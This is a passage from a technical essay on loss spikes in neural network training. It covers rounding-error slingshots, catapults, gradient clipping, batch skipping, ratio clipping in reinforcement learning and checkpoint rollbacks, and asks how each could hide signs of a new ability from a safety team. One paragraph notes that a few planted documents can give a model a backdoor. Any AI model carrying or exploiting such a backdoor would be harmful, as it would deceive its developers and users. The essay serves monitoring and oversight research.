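| Wrong | −9 | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Wrong | −9 | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |

The computed gradients don't sum to zero as they should. The wrong answers' gradients remain because the software never adds those numbers to 1.

Adam turns this small error into a spike. When nearly all the examples have passed the limit, the gradients almost vanish and Adam's average of squared gradients, $v$, shrinks. When a few examples later slip back below the limit, the gradient for their right answers returns. Adam divides this gradient by the square root of $v$, which is still tiny, so the update is large, much as in the spikes that Bai and colleagues studied.

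Liu and colleagues worked out the size of the resulting step. Before the spike, a typical gradient was $3 \times 10^{-9}$. The returning gradient is at least $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$, about 40 times larger. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, Adam's averages become

$$m = 0.9\,(3 \times 10^{-9}) + 0.1\,(1.19 \times 10^{-7}) \approx 1.46 \times 10^{-8},$$

$$\sqrt{v} = \sqrt{0.95\,(3 \times 10^{-9})^2 + 0.05\,(1.19 \times 10^{-7})^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-8}.$$

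At a learning rate of 0.001 and an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, the update is about $4 \times 10^{-4}$, compared with an average of about $10^{-5}$ just before. Updates measured during a real spike clustered around plus and minus $4 \times 10^{-4}$, as the calculation predicts. Changing so many weights by that much at once makes the model's predictions almost random.

The two papers start from the same rounding error but differ on why examples slip back. Liu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the unbalanced gradients make the last layer's average weights and average inputs grow exponentially in opposite directions, until some examples lose their lead. To test this, they forced the gradients to sum to zero, and the spikes went away. Barron and colleagues put more emphasis on weight decay and the leftover gradients of the wrong answers.

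The effect also occurs outside modular arithmetic. Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and all 20 runs spiked. A fifth kind, ResNet18, never spiked, apparently because it learned too quickly for the feedback loop to build up. Using float64 does not remove every spike. In one narrow network, it removed the late spikes but not the early ones, because the early ones came from the steepness of the loss itself.

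### Learning without the spikes

The float64 result shows what triggers a slingshot, but not whether the model learns better or worse without it. To test this, Barron and colleagues rewrote the loss calculation so that the software never loses the small number when computing the gradient of the right answer. With this change, the spikes disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic too.

In two arithmetic tasks, the spike only damaged the model. With weight decay, the corrected models grokked addition modulo 31 sooner in all five runs and reached 100% accuracy on unseen problems, while the uncorrected models averaged 94%, give or take 5 points. The gap was larger on the second task, $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay. Both versions learned at the same pace until they reached 61% accuracy. Then the uncorrected model hit the rounding limit at about step 1,250, its loss spiked and its accuracy fell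 to 23%, while the corrected model went on to reach 85%.

However, removing spikes is not enough to make a model learn. Barron and colleagues also tried forcing the gradients to sum to zero, as Liu and colleagues had done. This removes the spikes but leaves the gradient for the right answer far too small. At an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-12}$, models trained this way stayed below 50% accuracy on unseen problems, while the corrected models reached 99.6%. Neither version had slingshots, so the difference in learning must have come from the gradient.

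The rounding error may have helped in one setting. Some networks rescale their internal signals just before the last layer, so enlarging the earlier weights doesn't change the output but makes each later update relatively smaller. According to Barron and colleagues, a slingshot in such a network without weight decay acts like an accidental cut in the learning rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the spikes push a model out of a state where it has stopped learning. They also cite an estimate that plain gradient descent would need about $10^{100}$ steps to grok under this loss without weight decay. The rounding error therefore plausibly helped in the original experiments, even though a properly configured model does better without it.

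A safety team needs to distinguish a spike that causes a transition from one that only marks it. A marker can be useful even if a bug produced it. Someone who tested the modular-division model after each slingshot would have found it better at unseen problems nearly every time. Tracing a spike to rounding therefore doesn't rule out that the model also changed in other ways.

The marker is also easy to lose. If a team corrects its loss calculation or turns on weight decay, the model still groks, probably sooner, and the training loss no longer jumps when it does. Either change is good engineering, but the team then gets less warning of the new ability.

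### Catapults

Some researchers think spikes can improve a model directly. The usual example is a catapult, in which a learning rate too high for the current part of the loss surface moves the model to a flatter part.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* illustrates this with a model that has only two weights and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The loss is zero wherever $w_1w_2 = 1$, which forms a long curved valley. The steepness across the valley is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is lowest, at 2, where both weights equal 1, and much higher far from that point. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.95, gradient descent is stable only where the steepness is below $2/\eta$, or about 2.11. A run that starts above this limit overshoots from one side of the valley to the other, and the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The run then settles where the steepness is 2.01, low enough that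 it no longer overshoots.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, found the same pattern in small image networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, which uses batches but lacks Adam's scaling. Their measure of steepness dropped after each spike. They also split the error into components and found that the spike occurred only in the component where the network's output changes fastest, while the error in the rest kept falling almost steadily. The loss returns quickly to its old level because the spike doesn't disturb most of what the network has learned.

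They also tested whether catapults help a network learn the right features. Their measure, which has a maximum of 1, shows how closely the input directions the network responds to match the directions that determine the answer. On one artificial task, cutting the batch size from 2,000 to 5 produced more catapults, raised this measure from 0.81 to 0.95 and lowered the test loss from 0.74 to 0.42.

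Batch size changes other things besides the number of catapults, so the batch-size result alone proves little. As a check, Zhu and colleagues trained at a learning rate low enough that they expected no catapults, and batch size then made hardly any difference to the test results. In other experiments they provoked catapults by raising the learning rate partway through training, and the test error fell as the number of catapults grew. A higher learning rate might still help for reasons unrelated to catapults. The benefit also disappeared on tasks where the answer depended on every direction in the input.

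This is the best evidence that a spike can improve a model. But the improvement is a gradual gain in general accuracy, and these experiments show nothing like a dangerous skill appearing from one step to the next. The networks were small, most of the tasks involved images, and the loss was the squared error. The spikes in large language-model runs may not be catapults. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* also lists crossings of the stability limit and escapes from one low region of the loss to another as possible explanations.

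### Detectors that count only rises

The spike detectors that large projects use flag only rises in loss. The score from *K2-V2*, for example, flags losses well above the recent median. If the loss in the largest K2-Horizon run had dropped by 0.18 in one step instead of rising by that much, the score would have been about −15 and the detector would have recorded nothing. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) also counts only rises, with a cut-off of 3.2 standard deviations above the running mean.

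That design works well for catching a run that is about to fail, since failure raises the loss, but poorly for catching new abilities. Induction heads made the loss fall faster, both in Olsson and colleagues' models and in Singh and colleagues' small one. Grokking also lowers the loss, in its case on held-out data. Of the transitions described here, only grokking with slingshots raises the training loss, and a rounding error causes that rise.

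Flagging sudden drops in loss as well would not solve the problem, because the loss falls so fast early in training that almost every step would be far below the median of the steps before it. The transition could also happen too early. If induction heads formed after as many tokens in the largest K2-Horizon run as in Olsson and colleagues' models, the transition would be over by about step 147, before the first regular checkpoint and long before the detector's window of about 4,500 steps had filled.

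A detector that tracked the curve's slope would do better on this change, because the bump interrupts an otherwise steady flattening. It would also raise an alarm when the learning rate or the mix of training text changed, so someone would have to check each alarm against the training schedule. It would still miss an ability that affects the curve as little as arithmetic does.

### From small models to large runs

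The slingshot results apply only partly to large language models. Barron and colleagues say that leads as extreme as those in their experiments are uncommon in ordinary large-scale training. To pass the 32-bit limit, a model must assign wrong answers a total probability below about one in 16 million. The models in the grokking experiments could do that on every training example because they saw the same few problems thousands of times and each had one correct answer. Most text does not repeat that often or have only one correct continuation. Large runs also tend to use weight decay, which keeps the scores down, and small random batches, which make it unlikely that every example passes the limit at once.

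Liu and colleagues checked this with a language model of 110 million weights. Of the roughly 130,000 tokens in each step, about 4,000 (3%) had a loss of exactly zero, many of them in fixed phrases, such as the "org" in "example.org". So the rounding error does occur in language models. In their image experiments, examples that had not passed the limit kept supplying gradients, which stopped $v$ from collapsing and prevented a visible spike. The other 97% of tokens probably do the same in a language model.

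In the same test, greater precision surprisingly made the scores grow faster. After 100,000 steps, the model's average score was 183 with the loss computed in 32-bit numbers and 498 with 64-bit numbers. This result and Chen and colleagues' finding that higher precision keeps training stable can both be true, because Liu and colleagues measured how fast the scores grew, not whether the run failed. The scores also grew in Chen and colleagues' stable 32-bit runs.

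Lower precision could make slingshots more relevant. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the limit is a lead of only 5.5, which a model passes when it gives the right token a probability of about 99.6%. Language models are that confident about many tokens. But the standard set-up that Liu and colleagues used as a baseline still computed the loss in 32 bits, even though it used bfloat16 elsewhere. They warn that this kind of error could become a serious source of instability as training moves to coarser formats.

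The finding about induction heads applies better to large models, since Olsson and colleagues saw the same pattern in models ranging from tiny ones to one with 13 billion weights. But in the larger models, induction heads form in the first 1% or 2% of training, when the model can do very little. A reviewer worried about dangerous skills would be more concerned with the rest of training, where Olsson and colleagues found no second bump in the loss curve.

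There is little direct evidence from large runs, and it suggests that spikes either harm the model or have no effect. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a language model with about 300 billion weights, reports that spikes lasting a few steps had minimal impact on performance, while longer ones sometimes pushed benchmark results close to random guessing. The report does not mention a spike after which the model gained a new ability. But benchmarks cover only the abilities that someone thought to test, so they would not reveal an unexpected tendency.

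The first of the three claims therefore has real but narrow support. Spikes and new abilities coincide in small models trained for a very long time on tiny problems, and researchers have mostly traced those spikes to a bug. To find out whether they also coincide in a large language model, researchers would need saved weights from before and after a spike, and would need to run the same broad set of tests on both. They would also need to compare the results with those from an equally long stretch without a spike, because a model changes throughout training.

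## Clipping gradients and skipping batches

Clipping and skipping happen within a training step, after the software computes the loss and gradient but before it updates the weights. Both are automatic, so they can occur thousands of times in a run without an engineer looking at any of these cases.

### How clipping works

The norm of a gradient $g$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, $\lVert g\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. With a limit of $c$, clipping replaces $g$ with

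$$g' = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right).$$

Clipping leaves a gradient unchanged if its norm is below the limit. If the norm is above the limit, the software multiplies every entry by the same factor, which shortens the gradient but keeps its direction.

Open-1B, the model of 1.6 billion weights that Donaghy and colleagues trained, had a limit of 1.0. After the first 1,300 steps, which they treat as warm-up, its largest gradient had a norm of 6.88. Clipping would multiply that gradient by 1/6.88, or about 0.145, so an entry of 0.02 would become 0.0029. (The run never used this gradient, because a separate rule skips the update when the norm exceeds 5.)

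The median gradient norm for this model after warm-up was 0.128, so a gradient could be nearly eight times that size before clipping reduced it.

With Adam, clipping also changes the update less than the factor of 0.145 suggests, because Adam already divides by $\sqrt{v}$. For example, a weight's gradients might usually have size $a$ and average about zero, and then its gradient might grow in proportion to the norm, to 54 times the usual size. With Open-1B's settings ($\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$), Adam's averages and the resulting step, as a multiple of the learning rate, are as follows.

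| | $m$ | $\sqrt{v}$ | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | 5.4$a$ | 12.1$a$ | 0.45 |
| With clipping | 0.78$a$ | 2.0$a$ | 0.39 |

The two steps are nearly the same size, but clipping makes a bigger difference afterwards. Without it, $\sqrt{v}$ is left at 12 times its usual value, so the weight responds too weakly to later gradients. It takes about 75 steps for $\sqrt{v}$ to fall to where clipping would have left it. Clipping therefore mainly protects Adam's running estimate of the normal gradient size.

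### How often clipping acts

In Open-1B, clipping acted on 0.16% of steps after warm-up, always on single steps followed by immediate recovery. Donaghy and colleagues think these steps had odd batches, perhaps ones with few distinct tokens, and were not signs of instability.

Clipping was much more frequent at the start of the run. Roughly 215 of the 343 clipped steps were among the first 1,300, where about one step in six was clipped. Those 1,300 steps cover the first 4 billion tokens. In the models that Olsson and colleagues followed, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. If the timing was similar in Open-1B, clipping was most frequent just before and during the best-documented phase transition in language models. Nobody has reported that clipping delayed or changed anything in that period, but a team that starts keeping careful logs only once a run has settled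 would miss it.

The flagship K2-Horizon model had the same limit of 1.0. *K2-Horizon* reports that clipping acted on about 1.5% of the steps in the first data stage and 0.5% in the second, including steps on branches that the team later abandoned. In the first stage, that is more than 3,000 clipped gradients. The run also had fewer spike episodes in the second stage, 109 compared with 267 in the first, so the clipping rate may be an easy, rough measure of how unstable a run is.

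Clipping did not prevent those episodes. Chen and colleagues also clipped at 1.0 in all their experiments and still got both brief spikes and permanent failures. Clipping can fail partly because the gradient that starts a spike can be tiny. In the slingshots of the grokking experiments, it was on the order of $10^{-7}$ per entry, too small for any ordinary limit on the norm to catch.

### What a single norm leaves out

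Software can log the gradient norm before or after clipping. If it logs only the clipped value, every clipped step appears as 1.0, whether the original norm was 1.01 or 6.88. After warm-up, 33 steps in Open-1B had a norm above 2. In a log of clipped norms, they would look the same as the hundred or so steps that barely crossed the limit. The logs for Open-1B and K2-Horizon both record the norm before clipping.

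The whole-model gradient norm can show that something is wrong but not where. Two bugs that Donaghy and colleagues fixed before the released run illustrate this. In one trial run, the gradient norm of the network's first block passed 1,000 after about 2,000 steps, while the other blocks trained normally. Clipping then harms the healthy blocks, because it divides their gradients by the same factor of 1,000 or more. Adam can compensate if the shrinkage is steady, because $v$ shrinks too, but not if it is intermittent.

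The other bug is harder to see. From about 116 billion tokens on, the overall gradient norm rose slowly because of a fault in the low-precision attention code. The code returned a gradient of exactly zero for the weights that produce the queries (the numbers each token uses to search earlier text), and another set of weights kept growing to compensate. The overall norm is calculated from a sum of squares, which can't show that one of its terms is zero, but separate norms for each type of weight would have shown the zero gradient at the first step it occurred.

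Clipping doesn't alter the logged loss for an unusual batch, because the software computes the loss before clipping. But the log doesn't show how the full gradient would have changed the model. Finding out would require repeating the step from a saved checkpoint with clipping switched off.

### Clipping and grokking

The most direct test of whether clipping can interfere with a phase transition used a very small model. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network with about 400,000 weights on arithmetic modulo 97 and on combining permutations. Its loss showed the periodic spikes that Thilak and colleagues call slingshots. Clipping the gradient norm shrank the spikes, and a lower limit shrank them further. With clipping, the model still generalised but took longer to do so.

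Plain gradient descent with very small steps can illustrate their explanation. Without clipping, the loss falls at a rate of $\lVert g\rVert^2$. Clipping the gradient norm at $c$ reduces that rate to $c\lVert g\rVert$ whenever the norm exceeds $c$. With a norm of 10 and a limit of 1, for example, the loss falls ten times more slowly. Drastically cutting the learning rate also made the spikes smaller and generalisation slower.

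Clipping leaves the rounding error in place and shortens every large update, useful or not, which is probably enough to explain why it delayed grokking. Barron and colleagues' models grokked sooner once corrected arithmetic had removed the spikes, which is a reason to doubt that the spikes were helping. Notsawo and colleagues do not say how long the delay was, so their finding supports only the direction of the effect.

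Losing a signal matters more to a safety team than a delay, and the same paper also has evidence about lost signals. The researchers measured how strongly the training loss oscillated over the first 400 steps and compared this with accuracy on unseen problems after 10,000 steps. Across many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, runs with the right kind of early oscillation tended to grok. The relationship was imperfect because high learning rates increased the oscillation without producing grokking.

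In this toy setting, fluctuations in the loss that an engineer might want to suppress helped predict an ability that appeared thousands of steps later. The researchers did not test whether the prediction still worked with clipping on. I expect it would work less well, since clipping reduced the spikes.

### Limits for individual weights

A norm limit treats the whole gradient as one object. Some newer methods set a limit for each weight. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, compare each weight's gradient $g_i$ with Adam's running average $v_i$ of its square. If $g_i^2/v_i$ is above a threshold $\theta$, the optimizer replaces the gradient with

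$$\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\sqrt{\theta\, v_i},$$

which keeps its sign and caps its size at $\sqrt{\theta}$ times the recent typical value. The optimizer also clears both of Adam's running averages at regular intervals and then raises the learning rate gradually over 150 steps.

Suppose one weight's gradient is 60 times its usual size and another's is normal. Measured in multiples of their usual sizes, the gradient is (60, 1). Clipping its norm to 7 gives about (7, 0.12), so the second weight loses most of its update because of the first. Capping each weight's gradient at 7 instead gives (7, 1). The second weight then gets its normal update, but the direction of the gradient changes.

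The case for this method rests on measurements by Huang and colleagues, who tracked individual gradients through the first 1,000 steps of training in language models with 60 million to 1 billion weights. Some gradients reached up to 1,000 times their usual size. These jumps occurred in every type of layer, most often in those that rescale the model's internal signals. Cleaner training text made the jumps rarer but did not eliminate them. At those moments the loss showed only small bumps, which the researchers say are easy to overlook.

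They then tested whether the jumps were useful by setting every outsized gradient to zero in a model with 60 million weights. The finished model predicted text slightly better. To suggest why, they ran a simulation in which they fed Adam random gradients averaging 0.1 and inserted a single value of 10 at step 30. Adam's average of gradients took about 50 steps to recover, but its average of squared gradients, which decays slowly with $\beta_2$ at 0.999, had not recovered after 200.

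This is good evidence that most outsized gradients are noise, at least early in training and in small models, but weaker evidence that none of them matter. The researchers judged the result by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, and an uncommon skill barely affects that average. A text that teaches something new might well produce large gradients in a few weights, and a limit on each weight's gradient would shrink them. Nobody has tested whether this happens. In the final method, the researchers chose to shrink outsized gradients instead of deleting them, reasoning that deletion throws away useful information about direction.

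### Skipping the batch

Skipping goes further than clipping and discards the update. The best-known example is Google's PaLM. Chowdhery and colleagues reported roughly 20 spikes while training the largest model. After each spike, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before it and skipped 200 to 500 batches, which covered the text from before and during the spike. They skipped between 4,000 and 10,000 batches over the whole run. Each time, the model had already trained on around 100 of the skipped batches without a spike.

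The spikes did not return at those points after the batches were skipped. The same batches caused no spike when training started from a different checkpoint, so the text alone did not cause the spikes. Skipping may have worked because the model trained on different text while it was in a fragile state.

PaLM's method needed people to notice the spike, choose a checkpoint and restart the run. Automatic rules remove that work. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested a rule that skips an update if the loss or the gradient norm is more than seven standard deviations above its recent average. With a baseline loss of 0.89 and typical fluctuations of 0.012, as in the K2-Horizon run, the rule would skip any batch with a loss above about 0.97.

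Open-1B's rule uses a fixed threshold. If the gradient norm before clipping exceeds 5, the software skips five updates. This happened twice, at step 1,782 (norm 5.78) and step 43,737 (norm 6.88), so the run skipped ten of its 80,957 updates. The largest norm, 7.06 at step 247, did not trigger a skip, so the rule was presumably off during warm-up.

A rule that skips batches with high loss can easily skip the wrong one. The software computes the loss on each batch using the weights from the previous update. If that update was harmful, the next batch gets a high loss even if its text is ordinary, and skipping that batch leaves the damaged weights in place.

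Chen and colleagues allowed for this when they tested skipping in October 2026. They trained a model with 162 million weights at a deliberately high learning rate so that its loss spiked often. Whenever the loss on a batch was more than seven standard deviations from its average over the last 1,000 steps, they skipped the batch and restored the optimizer's state from one step earlier, or from two steps earlier in a second version. Both versions only delayed the spikes. After a few steps, the model's average output score swung sharply again and the loss spiked on other batches.

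*Every FLOP Counts* reports better results from skipping updates during spikes in a model with about 300 billion weights. The loss curve was smoother and benchmark scores kept improving, although the report compares only one pair of loss curves. The two results are compatible. One skip solves the problem if the batch is odd and the model is otherwise stable, but in an unstable model the next slightly unusual batch will set off another spike. A team that records its skips can use their timing to tell which case it has. Open-1B's two skips, nearly 42,000 steps apart, look like odd batches. A dozen within a few hundred steps would point to an unstable model, and continuing to skip would only postpone the diagnosis.

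### What the skipped text contains

Each Open-1B batch at the time of the skips held 4.7 million tokens, or about 3,500 documents of average length. The ten skipped updates therefore left out about 35,000 documents, or 0.01% of the training text. Two thirds of that text came from general web pages, 12% was code and 8% was science and mathematics. The run ended before it had used up any source, so the skipped documents did not appear in later batches.

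Because the software shuffles the documents, a skipped batch is close to a random sample of the rest of the training data. Skipping a few batches should not affect any ability that depends on common text. PaLM's training run skipped thousands, but the same reasoning applies as long as the text was well mixed.

A training run can also skip a batch without losing its text. The software in *Every FLOP Counts* puts the skipped examples back into later batches at random, so the model learns from them when it is in a different state. This addresses most of the concern about lost data. It also shows which passages cause trouble every time they return, and those are probably worth reading.

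The worry is more serious when a rule consistently selects the same kinds of text. A high loss means that the model assigns a text a low probability. This happens with repeated characters and corrupted files, but also with rare languages, unusual notation and encoded messages. A rule that acts on single tokens singles out such text, but a rule that acts on whole batches rarely does, because thousands of ordinary documents in the batch dilute its effect on the loss.

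Chen and colleagues tried leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss. During a brief spike, a small group of tokens had losses above 100. If 0.2% of the tokens in a batch have a loss of 100 each, they add 0.2 to the average, which is enough for a visible spike on a smooth curve. Leaving these tokens out removed the major spikes, but the model learned more slowly overall, so some of the discarded tokens were evidently useful.

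The worst single prediction came from a harmless passage that mentioned the 50th commemoration of a war and then began the word "Commandery". After "Command", the correct continuation was "ery", but the model assigned almost all the probability to "ible", which gave a loss of 610. When the researchers replaced only "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. They found no pattern in the affected tokens that they could use as a filter. An engineer checking that passage for bad data would find nothing wrong, because the fault was in the model.

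Skipped batches may also contain text planted by an attacker. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few planted documents can be enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. If planted text caused a spike, skipping it would help, but the team would still want to know that someone had tampered with its data. That is a reason to read skipped batches, though doing so won't reliably find backdoors, because planted text might not cause a spike. An outside auditor who replays the run also needs the list of skips, because applying an update that the original run skipped will produce different weights.

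### Clipping rare tokens in reinforcement learning

The clearest case of a stability technique affecting an emerging behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, a different stage of training that uses a different kind of clipping. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in good answers. Developers usually make several updates from one set of answers, so the model soon differs from the version that wrote them. Two common methods, PPO and its relative GRPO, use clipping to limit how far each token's probability can move during these updates.

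For each token, the software computes the ratio $r$ of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. If $A$ measures how much better than expected the answer scored, the method maximises

$$\min\big(rA,\; \operatorname{clip}(r,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function moves any value outside the range to its nearest end. Once a token in a good answer has a ratio above $1+\varepsilon$, the expression stops depending on $r$. The token then contributes nothing further to the gradient, a result that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training with human feedback, calls a "subtle failure mode".

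The limit restricts rare tokens much more than likely ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common value, a token that started with a probability of 1% drops out of the update as soon as it passes 1.2%. A token that started at 90% would have to pass 108%, so it can never drop out this way.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports this problem in the training of the reasoning model of the same name, developed by the Chinese company MiniMax. The tokens affected included "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning and takes another path. The base model rarely used them. After the first update on a set of answers, clipping prevented them from contributing to the remaining updates on that set.

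The developers replaced the method with one they call CISPO, which caps a token's weight instead of dropping the token. If a token has a ratio of 3 and the upper limit is 2, CISPO gives it a weight of 2, whereas PPO would give it no weight. Capping the weight introduces a slight bias, which *MiniMax-M1* acknowledges. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), which uses CISPO as a baseline, also notes the bias.

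A safety team would want to follow self-correction as it develops, because it changes both what a model can do and what its written reasoning looks like. In this case, a setting that developers had chosen for stability held self-correction back because the behaviour was new and therefore rare. The evidence is limited to the developers' own account of what they saw. It also does not show that the model would never have learned to correct itself under the old method, since the first update on each set of answers still took effect.

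Clipping the ratio removes particular tokens and keeps others, whereas clipping the gradient norm shrinks everything in a batch by the same factor, whatever the text says. The MiniMax result shows that a training technique can select against a behaviour without anyone intending it, but because of this difference it is not evidence that gradient-norm clipping suppresses new behaviour. The grokking experiment, where norm clipping only slowed learning, suggests that norm clipping has a milder effect. *Regularized Score Centering* describes a coarser form of selection than removing tokens, in which a method discards a whole answer when its combined ratio falls outside the accepted range.

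### What to record

MiniMax's developers could fix the problem because they looked at which tokens were dropping out, which a chart of the average reward would not have shown. Each of the other techniques also leaves only part of the evidence in an ordinary log.

| Device | What it can hide | What stays visible | Minimum to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping the gradient norm | The gradient's original size and the layer it came from | The loss on the batch | The norm before clipping at every step, for the whole model and for each layer |
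| Limits on individual weights | Outsized gradients behind a small bump in the loss | The loss, and the overall norm if the software logs it first | How many gradients in each layer hit the limit at each step |
| Skipping batches | What the model would have learned from the text | The loss and gradient norm that triggered the skip, if the software logs them before skipping | The step, the trigger and its value, the documents in the batch, and whether they returned later |
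| Clipping probability ratios | Which tokens stopped contributing | The average reward | The share of tokens clipped and the ones clipped most often |

These records take up little space. One norm for each of Open-1B's 24 layers at every training step is about 2 million numbers, or 8 megabytes, compared with about 3 gigabytes for a single set of the model's weights.

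## Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint

Clipping and skipping affect a single update, and training continues from the current weights. A rollback replaces the weights with an earlier copy, and the model repeats the training steps since that copy was saved.

### How far back to go and what to change

The simplest rule is to use the last checkpoint saved before the spike. *K2-V2* gives it as a formula. If the software saves a checkpoint every $I$ steps and the detector flags a spike at step $t$, training resumes from step

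$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{I} \right\rfloor \times I,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, a spike at step 84,114 sends the run back to step 84,000.

*K2-V2* calls this a rollback, though in the terms used here it is usually a restart.

The rule depends on the last checkpoint being healthy, but problems can start well before the loss jumps. The rounding errors that Chen and colleagues measured, for example, grew long before each failure. If the checkpoint was saved after the problem began, the replay is likely to fail too. Going further back makes success more likely, but the team has to repeat more training. For the largest K2-Horizon model, every 1,000 repeated steps means processing another 34 billion tokens.

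The team must also decide what to change in the replay. PaLM's developers skipped the batches around the spike, and the OPT team lowered the learning rate. If a team changes nothing, any difference between the original branch and the replay comes from chance or from the starting point. If it changes the data or the learning rate, that change could also cause differences.

Some teams avoid rolling back. The software in *Every FLOP Counts* skips the affected update and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists. The developers of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, whose training log is public as *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, let the run continue through a series of spikes because it always recovered. They later blamed the spikes on an unlucky set of random starting weights.

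The training loss can recover even when the weights have not. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) reports experiments that deliberately disrupted the training of a small image network. Without a rollback, the loss slowly came back down, but the overall size of the weights rose and stayed high. With an automatic rollback, the weights returned to their normal path. The experiments also suggest that the training loss alone is a poor trigger for rollbacks, since a simple rule based on it reacted late and often raised false alarms.

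### Forty rollbacks in one run

The K2 Team usually responded to a loss spike in its 375-billion-weight model by restarting from the latest checkpoint. In 40 cases it went further back, and 35 of those rollbacks followed a spike episode. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens, just under 1% of pre-training.

The table lists the figures for all six models. *K2-Horizon* calls the table's two data stages "phase 1" and "phase 2", but they are not phase transitions in the sense used here.

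| Model | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback (steps) | Spike episodes on erased branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 | 2 of 67 (3%) |
| 3.7B | 1 | 0.1 | 453 | 1 of 226 (0.4%) |
| 7B | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 | 106 of 509 (21%) |
| 32B | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 | 5 of 105 (5%) |
| 36B | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| 375B, first data stage | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 | 184 of 267 (69%) |
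| 375B, second data stage | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 | 38 of 109 (35%) |

A spike counts again each time a replay runs into it, so the 69% is not the share of distinct problems that the team cut out in that stage. Restarts also create erased branches, so a run that keeps restarting just before a bad stretch can add dozens of episodes to the total. The largest model's run did this near the end of its first data stage.

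### The trouble near step 199,500

Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. That is well above the 12.4 that random guessing would give, so the model was assigning high probability to wrong predictions.

The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again at almost the same place. Across ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542. In one, the loss had passed 9 by step 199,540, and the run stopped three steps later.

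The run then went back to step 196,000, and this time it didn't spike where it had before. Four later restarts from step 199,500 also passed that point without a spike, presumably using the checkpoint that the replay had saved there.

Spikes soon returned near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near step 200,520. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, and got past that stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000. If most of those attempts ended in a spike, this stretch accounts for about a fifth of the 184 erased episodes.

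An automatic monitor can repeat itself like this because nothing limits how often it resumes from the same checkpoint. The K2 Team left out such a limit on purpose. When a run repeatedly fails at one step, an engineer can see that the checkpoint is suspect and decides how far back to go.

### Spikes as a property of the model's state

The counts suggest that the weights at step 199,500 mattered. Before the deeper rollback, five of six attempts failed at this point. Afterwards, none of five did. If every attempt had been equally likely to fail, the chance that all five failures would fall in the first group is

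$$\binom{6}{5} \Big/ \binom{11}{5} = \frac{6}{462} \approx 1.3\%.$$

The K2 Team chose this episode as an example because it was striking, so the true evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.

The text may still have contributed, since five attempts failed within five steps of each other. But the original run had already passed step 199,538 when its loss spiked near step 199,555. If it trained on the same batches in the same order, a fragile model explains this better than a single harmful batch does.

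Identical weights, optimizer state and batches should give identical results if the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. On a large cluster it often isn't, because the machines can add numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently. Differences that small would usually have little effect over 38 steps. The one attempt that got through started from step 196,000, which gave the differences 3,500 steps to grow, so it could have reached step 199,500 with noticeably different weights.

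On this reading, a deeper rollback gives training another chance to reach a less fragile state but does not remove the cause of the fragility. This would explain why the spikes returned a few hundred steps later, though *K2-Horizon* does not establish it.

The argument that a rollback only delays a real change holds for an ability that depends on the training text. But a tendency that depends on the exact weights could develop on one branch and never on the other.

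In an earlier episode, the loss began climbing at step 84,114, rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It was still above its baseline at step 84,547, where the branch ends. The run resumed from step 82,001, and the replay passed through the same steps without a spike. The nearest earlier checkpoint would have been at step 84,000, so this rollback went about 2,000 steps further back than the monitor's rule required.

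Of the roughly 2,550 steps the team discarded, about 2,110 were ordinary training before the spike. But the discarded steps with a loss above 2 covered about 5 billion tokens, twice as many as in the window in which induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' models. That is enough training for a substantial change, though nobody knows whether one occurred.

The regular checkpoints at steps 84,250 and 84,500 would have recorded the model's weights during the excursion, but the K2 Team deletes most regular checkpoints. It also did not measure its tracked benchmarks on the 375-billion-weight model during the first data stage, so the published evidence for this branch is a loss curve.

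### Choosing a checkpoint for OPT-175B

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes an older, more manual version of the same work. The team trained a 175-billion-parameter model at Meta on 992 processors. Over two months, hardware failures unrelated to the loss led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. When the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint.

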